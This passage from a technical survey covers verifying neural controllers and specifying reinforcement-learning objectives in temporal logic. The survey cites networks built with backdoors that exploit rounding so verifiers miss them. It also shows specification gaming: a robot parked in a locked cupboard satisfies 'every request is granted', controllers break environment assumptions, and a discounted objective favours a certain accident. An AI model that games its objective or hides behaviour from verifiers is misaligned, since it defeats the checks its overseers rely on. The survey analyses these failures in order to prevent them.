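Vehicle compiles one specification into three forms. For training, it produces a loss function, whose value the training algorithm tries to reduce. DL2, one of the available translations, turns a requirement a ≤ b into max(0, a − b). At c = 20, a dose of 300 would raise the concentration to about 32.5, so the loss is about 2.5. A dose of 200 would raise it to 28.3, so the loss is zero. The training algorithm samples inputs from the permitted ranges and adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, either while training on ordinary data or in a separate stage afterwards.

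Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues stress that a low loss on sampled inputs doesn't prove the property for every input. Vehicle therefore also compiles the specification into queries for Marabou. Like VNN-LIB files, these queries describe the violations to rule out. Vehicle can't verify more than Marabou can, so it rejects non-linear specifications, with an explanation of where the non-linearity comes from.

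The third form is code for a proof assistant. It represents the network as a function with no visible contents and the verified property as an axiom about that function, which Rocq accepts without proof. The person writing the proof can use the axiom wherever the function appears, much like a refinement type. Vehicle also stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file, so that the proof assistant Agda stops accepting the proof if someone retrains the network. By 2026 Vehicle could also export to Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, but without this check.

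Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations into losses and verifier queries are sound, but they had not formalised the export to proof assistants. For the export, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues give a written proof that assumes Vehicle's type checker and several other parts of the compiler are correct. Anyone who relies on the final theorem about doses also has to trust Vehicle and Marabou.

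### From one call to unlimited time

A refinement type for the controller describes a single call and has no operators for time. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues get a guarantee for unlimited time by splitting the problem in two. Marabou proves a property ψ of the actual network, and a person proves in a proof assistant that any controller with property ψ keeps the whole system safe:

ψ(network) and, for every f, ψ(f) ⇒ system with f is safe

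In the car example, the road extends 3 metres to each side of its centre, the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and each sensor reading is wrong by at most 0.25. At each step, the car moves by its own velocity plus the wind speed.

Suppose the car was at position p, is now at q, and will next be at r. If neither velocity nor wind changed, it would repeat its last move and reach 2q − p. Adding the controller's change u and the wind's change g gives r = 2q − p + u + g. The sensor errors can make 2b − a differ from 2q − p by at most 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The verified property bounds u + 2b − a by 1.25, so r is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre.

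The car is therefore still on the road. Its next reading will also be within 3.25 metres, so the property applies again at the following step. By induction, the car never leaves the road. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) used a controller with more than 20,000 neurons for this proof, though they conceded that the problem was easy and the network far larger than necessary.

For vancomycin, the total concentration is the sum of the contributions from all earlier doses. The proof requires the interval between doses to be at least as long as the time to the peak, so that every earlier contribution is already falling when the next dose arrives. Suppose a patient with no drug in the blood takes a dose of 700, using the example constants but an interval of 0.5:

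1. The concentration peaks at about 29.0.
2. After 0.5 units of time it has fallen to 21.5.
3. The verified property now limits the next dose to about 204.
4. A dose of 200 adds at most 8.3, and the earlier contribution keeps falling, so the total stays below 29.9.

The same reasoning applies at every later dose, and Rocq checks this by induction on the number of doses, in a proof of about 1,200 lines. Marabou confirmed the required properties for a network trained with Vehicle's loss function. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues believe the proof is the first of its kind in a general-purpose proof assistant for a system that changes continuously.

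For both proofs, someone had to find a condition on a single call to the network that is simple enough for Marabou to check and strong enough for the induction to work. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that not every system has such a condition.

### What the dosing guarantee leaves out

The theorem rules out an overdose but doesn't require the dose to be effective. A network that always returned a dose of 0.0005 would satisfy every property in the specification and leave the infection untreated. Minimising only the loss compiled from the specification would not favour an effective dose over this one.

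Training on dosing data can supply that reason. Sirman and colleagues simulated 50 patients over 24 days, used a hand-written rule to choose the doses, and trained their network to imitate the rule. They didn't evaluate how well the network treats patients, because they wanted to demonstrate the method rather than build a good controller.

The specification also changed because Marabou can't handle some strict inequalities. Sirman and colleagues had to require that the concentration stay strictly below C_safe, which no network can achieve when the concentration is already exactly at C_safe, even with a dose of zero. They therefore treat the top 1 per cent of the range separately. There, they require the network's output to be below a small number ε (0.001 in the example), and they count anything below ε as zero. The network always returns a positive number, so a real device would have to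 round outputs below ε down to zero for the proof to apply exactly.

The guarantee also depends on the patient's constants. If Vd is really 8 instead of 10, the dose of 700 produces a peak of 36.3, above the limit of 30. The Rocq proof works for any positive constants with ka ≠ ke, but Marabou has to check the network for particular values, which somebody has to estimate for each patient. Temperature and white cell count must also stay within the stated ranges. A recovering patient with a normal count of 6,000 white cells per microlitre falls outside them.

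The published theorem's model of the body also omits any drug already in the blood when treatment starts. The starting concentration affects only the choice of the first dose, and the total that the theorem bounds is a sum over doses given from then on. The argument could probably be extended to include the drug already present, because its concentration declines with time.

Sirman and colleagues also describe the sum over doses as an overestimate of the true concentration, but in their model the sum is exact and provides no extra safety margin. This is because elimination is proportional to concentration, so the effects of separate doses add up. The absorption formula fits vancomycin poorly, since the gut absorbs very little of the drug and hospitals normally give it through a drip for such infections.

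Rounding is a problem here, as it is for network verifiers. Vehicle's semantics uses real numbers and its Agda export uses rational numbers, while networks usually run in finite-precision floating-point arithmetic. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds terms.

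Cordeiro and colleagues cite an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that searches for inputs on which a network violates a property that a verifier has proved over the real numbers. They also cite networks that Zombori and colleagues built with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. The backdoors show that a network's designer can exploit rounding deliberately, even though accidental rounding errors might be tiny. According to Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, how to handle low-precision arithmetic is an open problem.

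### Probabilities and pairs of runs

The car example models randomness only as a worst case. If the wind changes by more than 1 on one step in a million, and the car takes a step every second, a change this large happens in about 0.36 per cent of hours. The theorem doesn't cover what follows, and plain refinement types can't express how likely such a change is. Cordeiro and colleagues suggest that neural networks would benefit from a probabilistic specification language.

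Researchers have extended refinement types to randomness mainly by comparing two runs of a program. HOARe² (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, *Higher-Order Approximate Relational Refinement Types for Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, 2015) gives a type to both runs at once. For a dosing function, such a type could express a hyperproperty, for instance that if two temperature readings differ by at most 0.1 °C, the resulting doses differ by at most 5 units.

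In a program that makes random choices, the type can instead limit how much the probabilities differ between the runs. This is the idea of differential privacy, which protects individuals whose data a program uses. If two databases differ in one person's record, a program M is ε-differentially private when, for every set S of possible outputs:

P(M(database 1) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(database 2) in S)

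Suppose a program reports a patient's yes-or-no answer correctly with probability 3/4 and reverses it with probability 1/4. A report of "yes" is then three times as likely if the true answer is yes as if it is no, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. For two independent reports on the same answer, this ratio can reach 9, and ε doubles to about 2.2. HOARe² can record ε in the type and add up the values as the program combines its steps.

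One drawback is that programmers have to write types relating the two runs, and an automated solver has to prove the resulting logical conditions. This kind of bound is also relative. An event that is at most three times as likely in one run as in the other could have a probability of 0.001 or 0.3, so differential privacy can't replace a limit on the rate of overdoses.

*Safe Couplings* (Vasilenko, Vazou and Barthe, 2022) extends Liquid Haskell, a refinement type checker for Haskell, to bound the expected distance between the results of two random computations. The paper applies this to two learning algorithms, stochastic gradient descent and temporal-difference learning. The proofs pair the random choices in the two runs, for instance by having both draw the same training example. A programmer has to supply much of the reasoning. The results concern the code of the learning algorithm, so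 a verifier such as Marabou would still need to check the weights it produces for a particular dosing network.

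## Linear temporal logic for a reinforcement learner

A person had to use induction to extend a claim about one call to the dosing network to unlimited time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can state a requirement on the whole run directly. Amir Pnueli proposed it for specifying programs in 1977, and researchers now also use it to set tasks in reinforcement learning, where a learner improves its policy by trial and error in an environment whose probabilities it doesn't know.

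LTL can state many such tasks briefly. Yang and colleagues list three standard exercises: keeping a pole balanced on a cart is written `G up`, driving a car out of a valley is `F goal`, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is `F G up`.

### The operators on one trace

An LTL formula combines atomic predicates with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and the temporal operators. For a trace w, let w[i] be the set of predicates true at step i, counting from 0.

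| Formula | Holds at step i if |
| --- | --- |
| a | the predicate a is in w[i] |
| X φ ("next") | φ holds at step i + 1 |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i to j − 1 |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds at some step j ≥ i |
| G φ ("always") | φ holds at every step j ≥ i |

F φ abbreviates true U φ, and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0.

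LTL traces are infinite, but the hospital robot's trip ends at the ward or in a collision, so we repeat its last label forever. The run from the first section has the trace { }, {person_near}, {person_near}, { }, {delivered}, {delivered} and so on. It satisfies F delivered because delivered is true at step 4, and G ¬contact because contact is never true. It also satisfies G(person_near → F ¬person_near), which requires that whenever a person is near, nobody is near at some later step. It violates ¬person_near U delivered because a person is near at step 1, before the delivery.

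The order of the operators matters. G F office means that the robot returns to the office again and again, while F G office means that at some point it enters the office and never leaves.

### Running a formula alongside the environment

A policy that sees only the current state may not be able to satisfy a formula about the past and future. Suppose a robot has to keep moving between a pharmacy and a ward, joined by one corridor, to satisfy G F pharmacy ∧ G F ward. In the corridor, the right direction depends on which end the robot visited last.

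To supply this memory, researchers translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one label at a time. For this formula, three states are enough:

| Automaton state | If the robot is at the ward | If it is at the pharmacy | If it is in the corridor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needs ward (start) | needs pharmacy | needs ward | needs ward |
| Needs pharmacy | needs pharmacy | round trip done | needs pharmacy |
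| Round trip done | needs pharmacy | needs ward | needs ward |

"Round trip done" is the accepting state. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton enters this state infinitely often, a requirement called a Büchi condition. If the robot stops visiting one end, the automaton stays in one of the other two states from then on.

The next step is to pair each state of the Markov decision process (MDP) with each automaton state. Three positions and three automaton states give nine pairs, which are the states of a new MDP called the product. In the product, a policy can go towards the pharmacy when the automaton is in "needs pharmacy" and towards the ward otherwise, without any other memory. As Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) point out in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, a learner doesn't need to know the MDP to do this. It can update the automaton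 state after every step and treat the pair as its observation.

A policy that flips a coin in the corridor also satisfies the formula with probability 1, since it almost surely reaches both ends infinitely often. It wastes many steps, but the formula has no deadline, so both policies get the same score.

If the probabilities are known, an algorithm can compute, in time polynomial in the size of the product, the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. The automaton can be the bottleneck, because translating a formula into a deterministic automaton can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023, *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*).

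If the probabilities are unknown, a common approach is to reward the learner whenever it reaches an accepting state and discount later rewards. With a discount factor close enough to 1, the policy that earns the most reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. How close the factor has to be depends on the unknown probabilities.

### Shields

An LTL formula can also restrict a learner that maximises something else. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a shield, a component that sits between the learner and the environment and blocks any action that could lead the system to violate a safety formula. One version gives the learner a list of permitted actions before it chooses, and another replaces a forbidden action after the learner chooses it.

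To compute a shield, an algorithm works backwards from the violations and treats chance as an opponent, so that anything that can happen counts. For the delivery robot and the formula G ¬contact, the steps are:

1. Mark the collision state as unsafe.
2. Block every action that might lead there. The only one is going forward from an occupied corridor, which leads to a collision with probability 0.1.
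3. Mark any state with no permitted action left as unsafe, and return to step 2. The robot can still wait in an occupied corridor, so the computation ends here.

The shield therefore blocks one action in one state, and any policy trained with it avoids collisions from the first day of training. Under the scoring in the first section, the learner settles on the cautious policy, which earns 76 points, because it can no longer earn the 78 points of the hasty policy.

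A shield of this kind can't enforce F delivered, because no single wait makes delivery impossible. It also doesn't account for how likely a collision is, so it would block every action in a system where every action carries some remote risk. Tools such as Tempest, which builds on the model checker Storm, therefore compute shields from probabilities.

The shield also relies on the labels. With the detector that misses a person one time in ten, the shielded robot collides on one trip in 275, the same rate as before.

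### A task that no learner can guarantee

When an LTL formula is the objective, a learning algorithm is usually judged by whether it is probably approximately correct (PAC). The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

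Yang and colleagues proved that this is impossible for most LTL formulas. Their argument starts with two small environments. In both, the learner begins in a state g and has to reach a goal h, so the formula is F h. It has two actions, and each usually leaves it in g.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First environment | goal h with probability p | dead end q with probability p |
| Second environment | dead end q with probability p | goal h with probability p |

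The best policy repeats the right action and reaches the goal with probability 1, however small p is. Repeating the wrong action leads to the dead end with probability 1. For any policy, the probabilities of success in the two environments add up to 1, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other.

Until the learner first leaves g, its experience is the same in both environments. The chance that N tries reveal the difference is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.00001 and N = 1,000, this is about 1 per cent, so in about 99 cases out of 100 the learner can only guess which environment it is in.

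More samples help if the learner knows p. Yang and colleagues derive a minimum of log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples, which is about 161,000 for δ = 0.1 and p = 0.00001. But the learner doesn't know p, and the minimum grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every environment, even if the learner can try any action in any state at any time.

The argument from the same two environments also applies to the formula G ¬q, "never reach the dead end". To extend it to other formulas, Yang and colleagues look for a run that loops forever but could, at any point, still leave the loop and get the opposite verdict. For F h, that run stays in g forever. They then attach the two rare exits to the loop, which recreates the problem.

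An LTL formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the formula holds. For example, a ∧ X a ("a is true for two steps") is finitary. An LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, which excludes simple safety formulas such as G ¬contact and simple liveness formulas such as F delivered.

Yang and colleagues also ran several published learning algorithms on the two environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms learned good policies, but the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of success rose steeply as p fell. An engineer who doesn't know p can't tell from a finite training run whether the algorithm has had enough samples.

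The theorem concerns guarantees over all environments, so it doesn't mean that learning from LTL usually fails. It matters most when the event that determines whether the formula is satisfied is rare, as serious accidents are.

A shield for G ¬q avoids the theorem only by also assuming that its builder knows which transitions are possible. The builder doesn't need to know how likely they are, but if the model omits the transition that leads to the dead end with probability 0.00001, the shield won't block it.

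### Ways around the theorem

The simplest way to make a formula finitary is to add a deadline, or finite horizon. For "reach h within 1,000 steps", with p = 0.00001, the best policy succeeds about 1 per cent of the time and the worst never does. The deadline makes the task learnable, but if the user tolerates an error of 1 per cent, every policy counts as acceptable, including one that heads for the dead end.

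A fixed horizon also makes some different requirements equivalent. Alur and colleagues point out that in the version of LTL for finite traces, G F p (for example, "keep returning to the office") and F G p ("settle in the office") both mean that p is true at the last step.

Discounted LTL gives each run a value between 0 and 1 instead of marking it satisfied or violated. Each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1, so events far in the future hardly affect the value. If p first becomes true at step n, F p has value λⁿ. If p first fails at step n, G p has value 1 − λⁿ, and if p never fails, G p has value 1. Alur and colleagues show that every such formula is PAC-learnable. If all the discount factors in a formula are equal, they can also turn it into a reward machine, which gives reward as events occur. If the factors differ, the best policy may need infinite memory.

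The discount factor changes which policy is best. For the delivery robot's specification F delivered, the cautious policy scores 1 without discounting and the hasty one scores 0.98. With λ = 0.9, the cautious policy scores about 0.78 and the hasty one 0.79, because waiting now lowers the score more than the occasional collision does. Their ranking switches at a λ of about 0.947.

For safety, the effect can be worse. With λ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to cause an accident at step 500 scores 0.993 on G ¬accident. A policy with a 1 per cent chance of an accident at step 1, and no chance of one later, scores 0.990, so the optimiser selects the policy that is certain to cause an accident. Under ordinary LTL, the first policy would score 0 and the second 0.99.

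Discounting can also hide a contradiction. No run satisfies G p ∧ F ¬p, which requires p to hold always and to fail eventually, so under ordinary LTL every policy scores 0. In the discounted version, which Alur and colleagues use as an example, the value of an "and" is the smaller of the values of its two parts, so the best policy keeps p true until the two values are about equal. For λ = 0.99, this takes 69 steps and gives a score of about 0.5, so the contradiction could be mistaken for a moderately difficult task.

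*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) explains why discounting works. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for any ε, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every such objective is PAC-learnable, though uniform continuity is not necessary for PAC-learnability. For discounted F p with λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, H is 459 steps. Undiscounted F p has no such H, since two runs can be identical for any number of steps and still score 0 and 1. Reward machines with discounted rewards are uniformly continuous, as is geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator has a random time limit.

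Perez and colleagues keep ordinary LTL but ask the user for one more fact about the environment, its ε-recurrence time T. This is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has entered a set of states that it will never leave and has visited each of them twice. The run up to that point is then enough to tell what it will do forever. Given T, the number of samples their algorithm needs is polynomial in T, 1/ε, the logarithm of 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

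They tested it on a small grid with a trap, where the task was to keep visiting two cells. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula requires about 71 million samples of an action in a state before the algorithm treats that action's probabilities there as known. The program took about 40 minutes. It always found an optimal policy, though the theorem guarantees only that the probability of satisfying the specification is within 6ε, or 0.3, of the best.

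In the two environments above, T is about 300,000 for p = 0.00001 and ε = 0.05. A user who can supply that number already knows roughly how rare the decisive event is. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on T for users who know only the smallest transition probability in the environment, but this bound can far exceed the true value. For the grid, which has 12 states and a smallest probability of 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19.

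Yang and colleagues mention a weaker option, in which the algorithm returns a policy together with whatever error bound it can prove. In the worst case, that bound is 1, which is uninformative.

### Comparing LTL with rewards

Training usually relies on Markov rewards, which score each step based only on the current state, the action and the next state. A policy's value is the average discounted sum of these scores. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares Markov rewards with LTL, reward machines and 14 other ways to state an objective.

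In this comparison, an objective ranks all the policies in an environment from best to worst, with ties allowed. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. The comparison settles this question for all 289 ordered pairs of formalisms.

Neither LTL nor Markov rewards can express everything the other can. In the example in favour of LTL, a robot in the first of two states can stay, or leave for the second and never return. Under the formula "never leave", the policy that always stays scores 1. Any policy that leaves with probability α > 0 at each step will eventually leave, so it scores 0.

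Discounted rewards can't produce this ranking, because a tiny change in a policy changes its discounted value only slightly. If staying earns 1 point per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the policy that always stays is worth 100 points, and one that leaves with probability one in a million at each step is worth 99.99.

The LTL ranking isn't obviously the better one. LTL gives the same score to a robot that lasts a million steps on average as to one that fails immediately, so optimising that score doesn't favour the first. If every available policy has some small chance of failure on every step, they all score 0 on "never fail" and training can't improve the score.

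The example in favour of rewards has one state, three actions and three policies, each of which always repeats a different one of the actions. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the actions rank the policies first, second and third. Because nothing is random, an LTL formula is either true or false of each policy, so it can divide them into at most two groups.

Subramani and colleagues describe the objective of producing a certain run with probability at least 0.5, with no credit for going higher. They prove that no method that scores each run separately and then averages the scores can express this objective. LTL objectives work this way, so they can't express it. The 1 per cent cap on collisions in the first section has the same form, so it has to be a constraint on the probability, which PCTL can express.

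The comparison assumes that environments have finitely many states and actions and that policies are stationary, meaning they depend only on the current state. Stationarity excludes the shuttle robot's policy unless the automaton state is part of the environment. The comparison also assumes that the atomic predicates in LTL formulas are the environment's transitions, so labels don't need to be derived from camera images.

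Subramani and colleagues also left out how hard each objective is to optimise. They suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general. They name five formalisms, including LTL and reward machines, that can each express a task the other four can't.

### Requests that never come

A standard requirement for systems that serve users is that every request is eventually granted:

G(request → F grant)

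Suppose nurses call a robot by pressing a button on its casing. If the robot parks in a locked cupboard, nobody can press the button, so there are no requests and the formula is true. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and maximising the probability of the formula can favour it.

Suppose the robot does its job well but permanently loses one request in a thousand. After 1,000 requests, the chance that it has granted all of them is about 37 per cent. With infinitely many requests, that chance is zero. The robot in the cupboard satisfies the formula with probability 1, so it gets the best possible score and the useful robot gets the worst. A shield doesn't prevent this, because parking in a cupboard breaks no safety rule.

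An obvious repair is to add G F request, which holds only if requests keep coming. But one request in a thousand is still lost, so every policy now scores 0. Even a perfectly reliable robot would depend on the nurses to keep pressing the button, unless it learned to press the button itself.

In reactive synthesis, an algorithm constructs a controller directly from a formula, typically of the form "if the environment meets its assumptions, the system meets its guarantees". Synthesis tools sometimes return controllers that satisfy the formula by making an assumption false. For example, a door controller might guarantee that everyone gets through, assuming that people keep moving out of the doorway. If the controller closes the door on someone, it breaks the assumption and no longer has to meet the guarantee. This problem predates the use of linear temporal logic in reinforcement learning.

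Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck published a synthesis method in 2019 that excludes such controllers. It adds a condition called non-conflictingness, which requires that the environment still be able to meet its assumptions from every point the system can reach. The method handles a widely used class of formulas called GR(1), in which the assumptions and guarantees are mostly things that must happen again and again. It has the same asymptotic complexity as ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

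If G F request is an assumption about the nurses, the condition rules out the locked cupboard, because no request is possible once the door is shut. LTL can't express this condition, since an LTL formula describes what happens on one run and the condition concerns what could still happen from each point on that run. The condition also doesn't require requests to be likely. A robot that parks where a nurse passes once a year leaves requests possible, so it meets the condition while avoiding nearly all of its work.

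### Counting and objects

LTL can count up to a fixed number, but the formula has to spell out each step of the count. "At least three deliveries" is F(d ∧ X F(d ∧ X F d)), where d is true at each delivery, and "a holds for 100 steps" is a conjunction of 100 terms. LTL can't require a self-check at every even-numbered step while leaving the odd-numbered steps unconstrained. A two-state automaton can check this requirement, so some learning algorithms, including the one by Perez and colleagues, accept automata directly.

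A finite automaton can't check that the number of doses dispensed never exceeds the number prescribed, because the difference can grow beyond any fixed number of states. In 2025, Varricchione and colleagues proposed pushdown reward machines, which add a stack to the finite-state machine. The machine can then keep count by pushing an item onto the stack for each dose prescribed and removing one for each dose dispensed.

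LTL also has no variables for objects. "Every patient who asks for help eventually gets it" needs a separate pair of predicates for each patient. With 200 patients, a monitor that records which requests are outstanding has 2^200 possible memory states, or about 10^60, and a patient admitted later has no predicates at all. First-order temporal logic can state the requirement once for all patients:

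for every x, G(asks(x) → F helped(x))

Full first-order temporal logic is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every formula whether some run satisfies it. In 2026, Olivieri and colleagues specified rewards in a more limited logic, LTL modulo theories over finite traces. Its basic statements can be formulas about numbers and other data, such as "the battery charge is more than twice the distance to the charger". A quantifier has to stay within a single moment, so the logic can express "no patient is waiting now" but can't directly express "every patient who asks for help eventually gets it".

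Quantitative extensions of LTL keep the predicates but replace the true-or-false verdict with a numerical value. In discounted LTL, for example, this value depends on time. In 2025, Adalat and Belardinelli used a quantitative LTL for finite traces to build monitors that give a learner graded rewards during a run. A policy that nearly satisfies a formula can therefore score more than one that makes no progress.

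## Signal temporal logic for a self-driving planner

Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses requirements on signals, which are quantities such as distance or speed that have a value at every moment. Linear temporal logic uses yes-or-no labels instead, so if the limit is 5 metres, a car 4.9 metres behind another gets the same label as a car 0.1 metres behind it. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced STL in 2004 for monitoring signals. Its atomic predicates are inequalities on signal values, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. For example, G_[0,60](d > 5) requires the distance d to stay above 5 metres for the next 60 seconds, and F_[0,30](v < 1) requires the speed v to drop below 1 metre per second at some point in the next 30 seconds.

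### The robustness value

An STL formula gives each run a number, the robustness value, as well as a verdict. A positive value means that the run satisfies the formula, a negative value means that it violates it, and the size is the margin. The following rules define the value at time t:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
| --- | --- |
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two robustness values |
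| G_[a,b] φ ("always") | the minimum robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |
| F_[a,b] φ ("eventually") | the maximum robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U_[a,b] ψ ("until") | for each moment in the interval, the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value before then; the maximum of these |

Suppose a car must get within 2 metres of a parking bay, and its distance from the bay is 12, then 6, then 1.5 metres. The margin is 2 minus the distance, which gives −10, −4 and 0.5. "Eventually" takes the largest of these, 0.5.

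For the rule "distance above 5 metres at all times", the margin at each moment is d − 5, where d is the distance to the car ahead in metres, and "always" takes the smallest margin as the drive's robustness. A drive that keeps 20 metres from the car ahead, except for one instant at 4.9 metres when another car cuts in, scores −0.1. A drive that stays at 5.1 metres throughout scores +0.1, so a planner that maximises robustness would choose it. But at 100 kilometres per hour, 5.1 metres is a gap of 0.18 seconds, far too short for anyone to react to sudden braking.

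A steady gap of 20 metres would score +15, so the score doesn't favour tailgating in itself. But it depends only on the smallest gap during the drive. Once a car has cut in at 4.9 metres, the score can't rise above −0.1, and staying at 4.9 metres for the next hour scores the same as dropping back to 20. If the shorter gap saves any time, a planner that is also rewarded for speed will keep it.

The minimum is useful because a drive with a robustness of 0.1 keeps the same verdict even if every distance reading is off by just under 0.1 metres. An average over time would rank the two drives the other way round, but it can hide a crash. The average of 999 readings at 20 metres and one at zero is almost 15 metres above the limit. Averaging across rules causes a similar problem. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives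 an example in which one rule is violated by 100 and another is satisfied by 0.1, and an averaging measure scores the combination at −50.

Reinforcement learning normally maximises an average over many drives, which has the same weakness. Suppose a policy scores −0.1 on nine drives out of ten and +15 on the tenth. It averages 1.41, so it beats a policy that scores +0.1 every time, even though it breaks the rule on 90 per cent of its drives. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) decline to optimise expected robustness in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*.

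### Nineteen rules for a driver

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for self-driving systems, built from 19 objectives collected from earlier research. Fourteen are STL formulas, including the rules on collisions, speed limits and clearance. The other five, on lane keeping, lane centring and comfort, are quantities to minimise. Every rule has a violation score, which is positive if a drive breaks the rule and grows with the severity of the violation. For a collision with a pedestrian, the score is the kinetic energy the car loses plus the energy the pedestrian gains.

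Two of the rules show why the choice of score matters. The rule on staying within the drivable area could be scored by how much of the car's area is off the road. For a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, this area stops growing at 10 square metres, once the whole car has left the road. A planner trained on the area alone would get the same score 1 metre from the road as 50 metres from it, so moving part of the way back would not improve its score. Chang and colleagues therefore add the square of the distance to the road, which gives a total of 11 at 1 metre and 2,510 at 50 metres.

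The paper compares two scores for clearance from other vehicles. The default is the worst shortfall during the drive, and the alternative is the sum of the shortfalls at each time step. Suppose the required clearance is 5 metres. One drive drops to 3 metres for a single time step, and another stays at 4.5 metres for 100 steps. The second drive is better by worst shortfall (0.5 against 2), but the first is better by sum (2 against 50).

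### Conflicting rules and rulebooks

A self-driving car can't satisfy every rule in every situation. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that came upon a scooter rider who had fallen into the road from the bike lane. The car couldn't both avoid the rider and keep its lane, so it swerved into the next lane, and nearly into oncoming traffic.

Joining all the rules with "and" doesn't help with such a choice, because the combined formula has the robustness of the worst rule, and the rules have different units. If a car is 1 metre too close and 3 kilometres per hour too fast, the speed violation is the larger number. In metres per second, the speed violation is 0.83, so the distance violation is larger.

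Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019, are instead sets of rules ranked by priority, in which some rules may rank equally or have no order between them. To turn the ranking into a number, Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. The error value of a drive is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks.

In the paper's four-rule example, each rule's weight is 2 raised to the number of rules ranked below it. "No collision" has three rules below it, so its weight is 2³ = 8. The next rule has two below it and a weight of 2² = 4. The two lowest rules, one of which is "right clearance", have none below them and a weight of 2⁰ = 1 each. A drive that breaks "no collision" and "right clearance" has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9. A drive that breaks all three lower rules but has no collision has an error value of 4 + 1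 + 1 = 6, so no combination of lesser violations outweighs a collision.

The error value records which rules a drive broke, but not how badly. A planner that minimised this value alone would gain nothing by braking once a collision was unavoidable, because a gentle impact counts the same as a fatal one. Distinguishing the two requires the violation scores.

There are more than 10³⁵ possible priority orders for 19 rules, so Chang and colleagues sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups. By default, safety-critical rules come first and passenger comfort is near the bottom. Users can reorder the groups to suit the situation. For an ambulance on duty, for example, they might rank progress above the rules on keeping to the correct side of the road.

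### Agreement with human preferences

To test the ranking, Chang and colleagues used Reasonable Crowd, an existing dataset of 92 traffic scenarios, each with several possible trajectories that people had compared in pairs. The rulebook picked the trajectory that people preferred in 80.9 per cent of pairs. A random forest, a statistical model trained on such preferences, matched them in 82.3 per cent, and an earlier rulebook in 78.4 per cent. Individual annotators agreed with the majority about 84 per cent of the time, so there was little room for improvement. The test left out progress and comfort because the dataset didn't support them.

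Chang and colleagues then changed the wording of some rules and repeated the test on the whole dataset:

| Change | Agreement with people | Preferences that changed | Pairs decided by a different rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.97% | – | – |
| Sum the clearance shortfalls instead of taking the worst | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Use the car's heading, not its future path, to decide which vehicles are ahead, left or right | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
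| Require only the car's centre, not all of it, to be on the correct side | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

Summing the shortfalls made almost no difference here. But the trajectories came from a dataset that predates the benchmark, so no planner had optimised them against either score. A planner that optimised against one of them could favour drives on which the two scores disagree.

In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default ranking favours a lane change to increase clearance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the violation. The clearance formula measures only the distance between car and pedestrian, not which of them moved closer. Adjusting the ranking for each scenario raised agreement with people's preferences to 85.97 per cent, though Chang and colleagues apparently measured this on the same preferences they used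 to choose the rankings.

### Two drivers under test

The benchmark's scenarios are programs in Scenic, a language for describing traffic situations with random parameters such as speeds and starting positions. The benchmark has 200 common scenarios, half with a pedestrian, and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. A language model drafted the near-accident programs from summaries of the reports, and people made minor corrections.

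Chang and colleagues used a driving simulator to test a rule-based planner that follows a given path and a policy trained through reinforcement learning. For each scenario, a search algorithm picked 30 sets of parameters, using earlier results to look for worse violations. The average error value in the table is scaled so that 1 means breaking every rule.

| Scenarios | Runs with a violation: planner | Runs with a violation: trained policy | Average error: planner | Average error: trained policy |
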